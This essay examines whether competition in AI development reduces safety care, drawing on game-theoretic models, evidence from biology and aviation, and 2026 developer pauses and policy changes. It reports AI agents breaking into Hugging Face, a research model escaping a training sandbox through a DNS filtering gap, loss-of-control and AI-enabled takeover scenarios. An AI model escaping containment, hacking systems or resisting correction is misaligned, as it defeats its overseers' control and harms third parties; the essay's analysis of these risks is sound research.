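People who favour racing also argue that fast progress helps alignment. Researchers can't easily learn how to control highly capable AI without having some to study, and those systems could do part of the research themselves. This is a reasonable point about how researchers learn, but it doesn't establish how long they need to study each system before building the next.

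Another problem is that every competitor can use the same argument. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes the reasoning as "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" could be Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. At most one of them can be the most careful, so most of those who race because they believe they are the most careful must be mistaken.

### Arguments that racing defeats itself

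In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) calls Amodei's strategy a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, argues that developers are closer to building human-level AI than to controlling it, and that scaling quickly will make China do the same. He also points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that people could lose control of AI. They differ from him mainly in expecting people to keep control.

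In the game, this is a disagreement about *p*. If Tegmark is right and *p* is close to zero, the winner and the loser both get about −20. It then hardly matters which country is more democratic, because neither will be in charge.

Tegmark wants countries to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they do for medicines and aircraft. They would develop tool AI as fast as they liked, but nobody could deploy human-level AI without quantitative evidence that people could control it. He thinks tool AI can provide nearly all the benefits people currently want. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because developers now sell their strongest models as agents. A country that bans its companies from selling such agents gives up benefits its rivals can get immediately.

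Tegmark's argument depends on the premise that control is unlikely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) does not rely on that premise. It starts from the beliefs of people who favour racing, who assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. The paper argues that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

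The first risk is war, because a rival that feared domination might attack the project before it was finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. Keeping the project secret would be difficult because the data centres, power supplies and staff would be hard to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but the race would then be very close, with no time to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

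The second is loss of control. To dominate everyone else, an AI has to be far more capable than every army and every other AI system, so it probably has to improve very quickly. That gives people less time to learn to control it, so anyone who expects a decisive advantage within months should have a lower estimate of *p*. Losing control would also be especially dangerous if the AI could defeat any army.

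The third danger is that whoever controls the AI could take over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if there is a "non-negligible" chance of any of these disasters, both countries would rather have no superintelligence, and each will hold back if it believes the other will. But a non-negligible chance isn't enough. In the illustrative game, a country races even against a rival that holds back unless the chance of disobedience is above 23 per cent, so a government that estimated the danger at 10 per cent could take it seriously and still race.

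In their example, whether the United States builds superintelligence depends on how confident it is of controlling it. It thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of control, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome and waiting a 20 per cent risk, so it builds. If it were only 70 per cent confident of control, the risk from building would rise to 30 per cent and it would wait.

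Treating domination by a rival as equal to losing control makes racing much more attractive once a rival is racing. If the loser's payoff in the game changes from −5 to −20, holding back is worth −20 whether or not the rival's AI obeys. Joining the race is then better if there is any chance of control. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials may reason this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Many people would presumably prefer living under a foreign government to human extinction, so it matters who decides whether to race.

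Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing is against a country's own interests. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not achieve domination. With these payoffs, they say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

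That is true only in a strict sense. With those numbers, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back (3 either way), and better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0). These changes alone therefore don't give it a reason to stop racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the outcome is worth 3 if the rival holds back, 1 if both sides race, and 0 if only the rival races. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of racing when provoked and a 20 per cent chance otherwise, holding back is worth an average of 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, while racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of racing either way, holding back is worth only 0.6, and racing is better because it is still worth 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival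 is certain to race, because they think no rival is.

So it matters a great deal whether China would respond to American restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the two countries were not yet racing to human-level AI, because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems and many leading models were open for anyone to download. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing comes almost entirely from American actors. If that is right, American racing could push China into the very race that people use to justify it. But China could be racing in secret, which public statements wouldn't reveal.

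Racing can also waste the safety research that is supposed to make racing acceptable. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a test that reveals a dangerous fault helps only if the developer is willing to stop, and a country determined to win may be unwilling to.

Rendall and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Aschenbrenner's healthy lead. His plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and to care enough about safety that it then uses its lead to persuade or force China to accept its safety regime. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A lead allows a country to be careful, but a government that raced because it expected an obedient machine might see no reason for caution.

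### Racing at an expected loss

Persuading governments that AI is dangerous might not be enough to prevent a race, because doubts about its obedience may not always lead to restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why by comparing deploying an AI first with letting a rival deploy first, when a catastrophe would hurt both equally.

Suppose a working superintelligence is worth 10 to the first player to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying it reduces a player's payoff by 1. The system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would reduce each player's payoff by 20.

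- Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 − 1, or −6.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.5 × 20, or −10.

The player deploys because it expects to lose 6 if it does and 10 if it doesn't. If the loss from a catastrophe were 40 instead of 20, the two payoffs would be −16 and −20. Deploying first would still be better by 4, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both payoffs.

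With these numbers, a player prefers to deploy first if a safe AI is worth more than 2, but expects a loss unless the AI is worth at least 22. The range between 2 and 22 is the "suicide region". Doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises the upper end to 42, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race despite expecting a loss.

Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have a stronger motive to deploy first. If a player thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 30 per cent, letting the rival go first is worth −14, so deploying first is better by 8 instead of 4. The paper calls the extra 4 a "saviour premium". This premium does grow with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI can have the strongest reason to race. But if the player thought its rival's AI had a 70 per cent chance of being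 safe, it would gain nothing by going first.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the rival will deploy if this player doesn't, so the model has no option in which both hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) considers the earlier decision of whether to start racing, and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. These findings are compatible with the suicide region, because fear of catastrophe can prevent a race but fail to stop one already under way.

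The model also assumes that competition doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. If it does, the size of the disaster matters again. In the two-country game, with a disaster payoff of −100 instead of −20, a country should join only if *q* is above about 93 per cent of *p*.

*Strategic Preemption* predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI disaster, wouldn't stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because the paper treats such an event as evidence that a catastrophe would be worse, when it could also show that AI is harder to control. In the example, if players cut their estimate of the chance that AI is safe from 50 to 10 per cent, they would want to go first only if a safe AI were worth more than 10, instead of 2. That could discourage a company expecting a modest prize, though probably not a government that expected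 to rule the world.

Sharing the prize would help more, because it reduces the motive to go first. By the paper's formula, the player that finished second in this example would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize for the first to wait as long as is best for both. Few governments would promise a rival nearly half of the prize. Monitoring could ease the pressure early in a race, but a player that learned its rival was about to finish might deploy an unsafe AI at once.

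A player who fully accepts the Jeeves view races because they expect to profit. They expect no catastrophe, so they are never in the suicide region.

### If the AI does obey

If the Jeeves view is right and a superintelligence does whatever its owner wants, loss of control is no longer a danger, but the owner may be dangerous. Even dictators currently need soldiers, police, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders, resign or warn others. An owner with enough obedient AI systems, and machines for them to operate, would need very few such people.

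The need for helpers protects against coups because any of them might expose the plot. Suppose a coup requires 500 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is less than 1 per cent. If obedient AI can do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 95 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over their own country. Those people might be company executives, the head of a government project or members of the security services. Aschenbrenner wants to prevent superintelligence from making totalitarian rule permanent, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

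One remedy is to make the AI less obedient. Katzke and Futerman argue that, like a soldier who should refuse illegal orders, the AI would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Anthropic's rules for Claude already allow some such refusals. But someone still has to choose the AI's principles, and a small group that can secretly retrain the AI can remove them.

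Another remedy is to divide control, for example by requiring a court or legislature to approve certain uses. This takes time and openness, but Katzke and Futerman expect a race to produce superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input. A government in a hurry may see the approval requirement as another delay.

A possible takeover at home also changes what a country's citizens can expect from racing. In the illustrative game, suppose the AI is certain to obey, but its controllers may use it to seize power, which leaves their fellow citizens with a payoff of −5 instead of 10. If the chance of this is above 47 per cent, citizens do better under mutual restraint than if their own country races alone and wins. If the AI has only a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the threshold falls to about 30 per cent. The people who decide whether to race may judge this differently, because many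 of them would expect to be among the controllers.

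## What do experiments, simulations and other industries show about care under competition?

The best evidence from outside the AI industry comes from biology, where scientists work faster and produce somewhat worse results when they fear that a rival will publish first. The evidence from airlines is more mixed. Experiments and strategy games resemble an AI race more closely, but their participants have little or nothing to lose.

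### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein used this field in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) to test whether competition lowers the quality of research. They expected important proteins to attract more teams and each team to hurry as a result, so that the most important proteins would end up with the worst structures.

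Scientists deposit nearly all their protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive checks how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the proposed shape fits data that the scientists set aside for testing, and how many parts of the protein are bent at implausible angles. Hill and Stein combined these scores into a quality index and analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

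The researchers couldn't observe how worried each team was about rivals, so they estimated how important each protein would have looked beforehand. They predicted its citations from facts such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Then they compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). They counted a protein as being in a race if a second team had already deposited its own version when the archive released the first. About 10 per cent of the important proteins were in a race, compared with 6 per cent of the unimportant ones. Teams finished the important proteins about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to take an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

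The difficulty of working on important proteins probably explains little of the gap. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which strongly predicts quality, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also found a gap of about half a standard deviation between projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing famous proteins can't be the main explanation.

Their most convincing check uses "structural genomics" groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to race. If difficulty explained the whole quality gap, their work on important proteins should be worse by the same amount as everyone else's. It was worse, but by much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate lowers quality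 by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. Competition would then account for about three fifths of the original gap.

However, structures in a recorded race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and usually don't know whether one exists. This is plausible in a secretive field, but it means the finding relies on importance as a stand-in for competition.

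They also used human proteins as a stand-in for competition. These were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the estimated effect was a 0.2 standard deviation drop in quality, which is large for so few extra races. Either scientists feel much more competition than the archive records, or something else about human proteins also lowers quality.

Hill and Stein therefore also ran an experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told them either that another team was almost certainly working on it or that probably nobody was. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The rival had a much smaller effect on the checks they planned. An index of six kinds of check was 3.4 per cent lower with a likely rival, although plans to repeat key experiments and run extra ones were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

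A larger survey of 8,237 researchers, in fields from ecology to optics, gave broadly similar results. But fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

Some of this hurry may come from an exaggerated fear of losing. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, reports that papers from second-place teams get 21 per cent fewer citations. Scientists expected 59 per cent fewer, according to a passage from the same article quoted by iSchools. AI developers could make a similar mistake, because they hurry for the prize they expect, whether or not it exists.

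The biggest difference from AI is that other scientists can redo a poor protein structure. Hill and Stein found that later work eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A developer whose AI resists correction may not get a second attempt. Poor safety work is also harder to spot, because AI systems have no safety score comparable to the quality score the archive gives every structure.

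On the other hand, a biologist who publishes a low-quality protein structure loses little, while an AI company that releases a faulty system could lose its customers or face ruinous lawsuits. The company therefore has a stronger reason to be careful, though it is also competing for a much larger prize. The protein study is good evidence that competition can reduce care, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect in AI.

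### Profits, competition and air accidents

Airlines resemble AI companies more closely in that their mistakes can kill people. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was 7.4 per cent lower. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

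This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. But the effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which makes it less likely that good management explains both profits and safety. The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect for the largest. She suggests large airlines may find it easier to pay for safety, or regulators may watch them more closely.

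Airlines' profits can fall for reasons other than competition, such as expensive fuel, so deregulation provides a more direct test. In 1978, the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, which let airlines compete much more freely. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. The Cato Institute's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* reports an average of 3.8 fatal accidents a year after deregulation, compared with 6.3 before. The Cato Institute is a free-market think tank, but its conclusion about harm agrees with Rose's.

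Air travel had been getting safer for decades as aircraft and air traffic control improved, so competition should not get the credit for the improvement. The government also kept its safety rules when it deregulated fares and routes, so airlines were competing on price under common safety rules. The economist Ian Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, which he attributes to market failures. The airline case is therefore encouraging about competition under a strong safety regulator, but it offers little evidence about competition without one.

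A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7 per cent less likely. This complicates Rose's finding, which would lead us to expect the most accidents at the airlines in the worst financial trouble.

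One possible explanation is that companies are most tempted to save a little on safety when the savings could decide whether they meet a profit goal. If AI developers behave the same way, a close race would be more dangerous than one with a clear leader, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The comparison is loose, though, because trying to meet a profit goal is different from trying to beat a rival.

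### A race with a risky shortcut

Experimenters can choose the incentives, which nobody can do with real airlines. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs as rival technology companies. They recruited the players online, and 44 per cent were South African.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

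A winner who had taken shortcuts could lose everything. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, the chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A player who chose it half the time faced half that risk. The experimenters' formulas give these average earnings, in units, for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
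|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a pair that always plays safe does far better than a pair that never does. But a player can easily beat a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of losing it. That move raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

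From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy each other. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe reply were about twice as high. However, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker still. That effect was statistically significant only when the analysis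 included each player's first move.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival. Unsafe moves paid more in every round, so some people might have chosen them even if they weren't racing anyone. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which people took more risks when most of the prize went to the winner or when they were unlikely to win, but the effect depended on the details of the contest.

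Players could lose only a few pounds, and an accident hurt only the winner who had caused it. Their position was more like that of a company risking a failed product than one risking a catastrophe for everybody. They could also see their exact risk on the screen, which no AI developer can. The game's most useful lesson for AI may be that making an accident more likely doesn't necessarily make competitors more careful, at least when one extra shortcut can still win the race.

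### Experts playing at an AI race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, they set policies and divide their research effort, and can keep some of these decisions secret. The most advanced AI in the game is either an AGI that pursues goals or a collection of services like the one Drexler proposed. A team that builds it usually has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

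The players knew more about AI than most people do. In at least ten sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training for such work. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Others were for AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students. A typical session outside the conferences had 8 to 12 players.

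Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a "few games", though they don't give an exact rate. Even then, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually broke the agreement. Players representing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research. In almost every session, the person running the game offered the winning team a chance to delay its AI, but no team ever delayed because of an immediate safety concern.

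That last result is striking because many of these players worried about AI safety in real life. But a bad dice roll kills no one, and it isn't much fun to reach the end of a game and then decline to finish it. Several teams often completed their AI on the final turn, when they had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting, whereas a real company that delays a release can still launch it later.

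The rules also helped produce the race, because the designers deliberately made companies pull ahead unless governments regulated them or planned for new developments. One purpose of the game is to teach people about catastrophic risks. The three people who ran the sessions had created the game, and they wrote the paper with one other colleague. They relied largely on their own memories, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

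Intelligence Rising is therefore poor evidence of how often real developers would cooperate. It is more useful for finding ways a plan could fail. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which is the danger Katzke and Futerman warn about. Negotiations that began only near the end usually failed to produce terms both governments could accept, so a plan to build a lead first and negotiate later may leave too little time.

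### How much care do competitors give up?

The protein study and its survey are good evidence that people hurry when they expect a rival to finish first. The games are consistent with this but can't establish it, because one had no comparison group without a rival and the other's rules made it a race.

Competition makes people hurry more reliably than it makes them less careful. Biologists with a likely rival planned to finish about a third sooner but to do only slightly fewer checks, and American airlines competed more freely without having more accidents. Airlines had a safety regulator, and a crash is very hard to hide. AI developers are in a similar position to airlines when a failure would be obvious to their customers, but are more like the biologists when finding a fault would take another six months.

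## Have AI developers slowed down under competitive pressure?

AI developers have slowed down several times, but usually for a few weeks and after something went wrong. They have also rushed tests and published safety documents late, and the leading companies have rewritten their safety policies to account for what rivals do.

A slowdown is good evidence of restraint only if it cost the developer something, the developer could have carried on, and its rivals kept going. A company that delays a model because it doesn't work yet isn't being careful, and a company that waits while everyone else waits isn't resisting any pressure. Few cases clearly meet all three conditions:

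| Case | Was it costly? | Could the developer have carried on? | Did rivals keep going? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 (2022–23) | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, but they were behind |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Probably | Yes, if it had enough chips | Yes |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
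| Anthropic's release pause (from 30 November 2026) | Too early to tell | Apparently | So far |

### OpenAI's two pauses

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, it concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

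OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It spent the time attacking its own research environments, repairing them and extending its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the company announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold because it wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models would behave as intended.

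OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, which OpenAI won't bill to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Over time, this could set the company back more than the pause did. A team with a fixed amount of computing power would have 83 per cent left for the work itself, equivalent to losing two months a year.

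Rivals didn't join the slowdown. The Next Web reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down, although its own models had also broken into real systems. Less than a month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

It is less clear that OpenAI could have carried on. Its software had just hacked another company, so it could hardly leave its sandboxes unrepaired. Holding back the largest run was more of a choice, because OpenAI was waiting for evidence about the models' behaviour as well as for better containment. But customers didn't wait long for Astra. By 11 September OpenAI had launched it, and demand was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

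OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the company's filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the emergency switch also failed. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. This time the company paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

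Google kept going, and by 30 September its Gemini 4 Argon had matched GPT-6 Astra. At Google's pace of about three index points a month, a complete standstill for the 25 days of both pauses would have set OpenAI back only about two and a half points. That is enough to fall behind an evenly matched rival but not to drop out of the race, and OpenAI ranked second in mid-November.

Some of the changes outlasted the pauses. In October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Under the August procedures, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause a run (Fortune, 2026). By November, a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds, but only after a person ordered a halt (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

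OpenAI also now thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the company's long-term aim as a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI. Even so, the requirement could slow development more than another two-week pause would, provided someone is willing to reject weak evidence when a rival is about to launch.

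### Holding back a finished model

Developers can also finish a model and delay its release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce spam and disinformation. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November. GPT-2 wasn't a product, so OpenAI lost little by delaying it, and other researchers had built their own copy by August.

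OpenAI gave up more by delaying GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022, then spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. But OpenAI had no close rival at the time, and it launched ChatGPT during the delay.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good at finding them. Many other customers would presumably have paid for it, but a company short of chips might have had to ration such a large model anyway. Anthropic also kept developing stronger models, so it limited access without slowing its research.

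### Signs of haste

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, founded the AI company xAI that year.

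Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their alignment then to studying bacteria to learn human psychology. This is a fair point about alignment research, but the 2023 open letter calling for a pause also wanted developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules with independent auditors. They could have started on that without more capable models. They began doing so in earnest three years later, after several accidents.

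Testing has also become more rushed since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. One former tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could explain some of the difference, and a small upgrade needs less testing than an entirely new model, but automated tests find only the problems that people have thought to look for.

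AI developers have sometimes released a model before publishing its safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first report on the model's safety about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one the following month.

A more serious dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 to regain its lead in coding. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the company's first model in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards required by the company's own framework, and so breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. If the watchdog is right, the case fits the claim that the race undermines safety well, because OpenAI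 skipped a precaution on the product it needed to catch up.

The Future of Life Institute also grades AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of human-level AI or superintelligence. The institute organised the 2023 letter, so it is not a neutral judge, and the grades predate most of the restraint described above. Low grades also don't prove that competition is to blame, since a company with no rivals might neglect safety too.

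### What the safety policies promise

Written policies are useful evidence because companies draft them before they know which model they will have to delay. Over time, these policies have made restraint depend more on what rivals do:

| Developer | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling whenever safety measures fall behind the models (2023) | Delay development if Anthropic leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant (2026) |
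| OpenAI | Don't develop a model further if its risk remains critical despite safeguards (2023) | May relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or deployment on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards aren't ready (2024) | Adopting the safeguards may depend on whether other organisations do so (2025) |

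Anthropic's policy change is the most direct evidence that the race undermines safety. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its central promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, explained that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. The company withdrew the promise after finding that it might have to keep it. Anthropic (2026) lists three more revisions of the policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July.

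OpenAI's clause is more limited. Before relaxing a requirement, the company has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Relaxing a requirement can be sensible. For example, withholding a model that helps people write malware protects nobody if anyone can already download a similar one.

But if several companies have clauses like this, one careless rival can give all of them a reason to lower their standards. Suppose four developers each refuse to sell a dangerous model unless somebody else already does. If a fifth releases one, each of the four can truthfully say that its own release adds little danger, although the public will face five such models instead of one if all four follow. OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

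### Anthropic after its threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic reached one of the thresholds in its policy, giving outsiders an unusual chance to see what the policy meant in practice. A company reaches this threshold when AI's help with research doubles the pace at which AI improves. In a 10 November filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not reached it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one was about a single model and the other about where the company's research was heading.

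The announcement may have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models Anthropic already had in mid-July had crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had also redefined the threshold that summer. A threshold doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can redefine it just before reaching it, though new evidence can be a good reason to do so.

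On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This may be the best example of restraint so far. Anthropic gave up sales at an awkward time, as it was preparing to sell shares, and it attributed the pause to the speed of development rather than a particular accident. It could also wait more easily than most developers because its model ranked first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the developer with a comfortable lead also takes the most care.

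However, the threshold is about AI speeding up research inside the company, and unreleased models can do that too. Pausing general releases keeps new models away from criminals and from rivals who might copy them, but it doesn't by itself slow the research and might even free some chips for it.

Amodei announced wider plans the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit the speed of AI development, especially to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He describes Anthropic's own actions as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, which the company hopes to formalise over time. He still rejects a pause in development as infeasible and undesirable. Under the policy Time described, Anthropic would delay development if it was in the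 lead and the danger was significant. By November 2026 both conditions arguably held, and Anthropic chose to delay releases.

### Offers to slow down together

Developers have offered to hold back under certain conditions since at least 2018, when OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI has never acted on this promise, since it would have to decide that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy.

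More recent offers to slow down depend on everybody doing so. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. They wanted the ability to slow down, whereas the 2023 letter had demanded an immediate pause.

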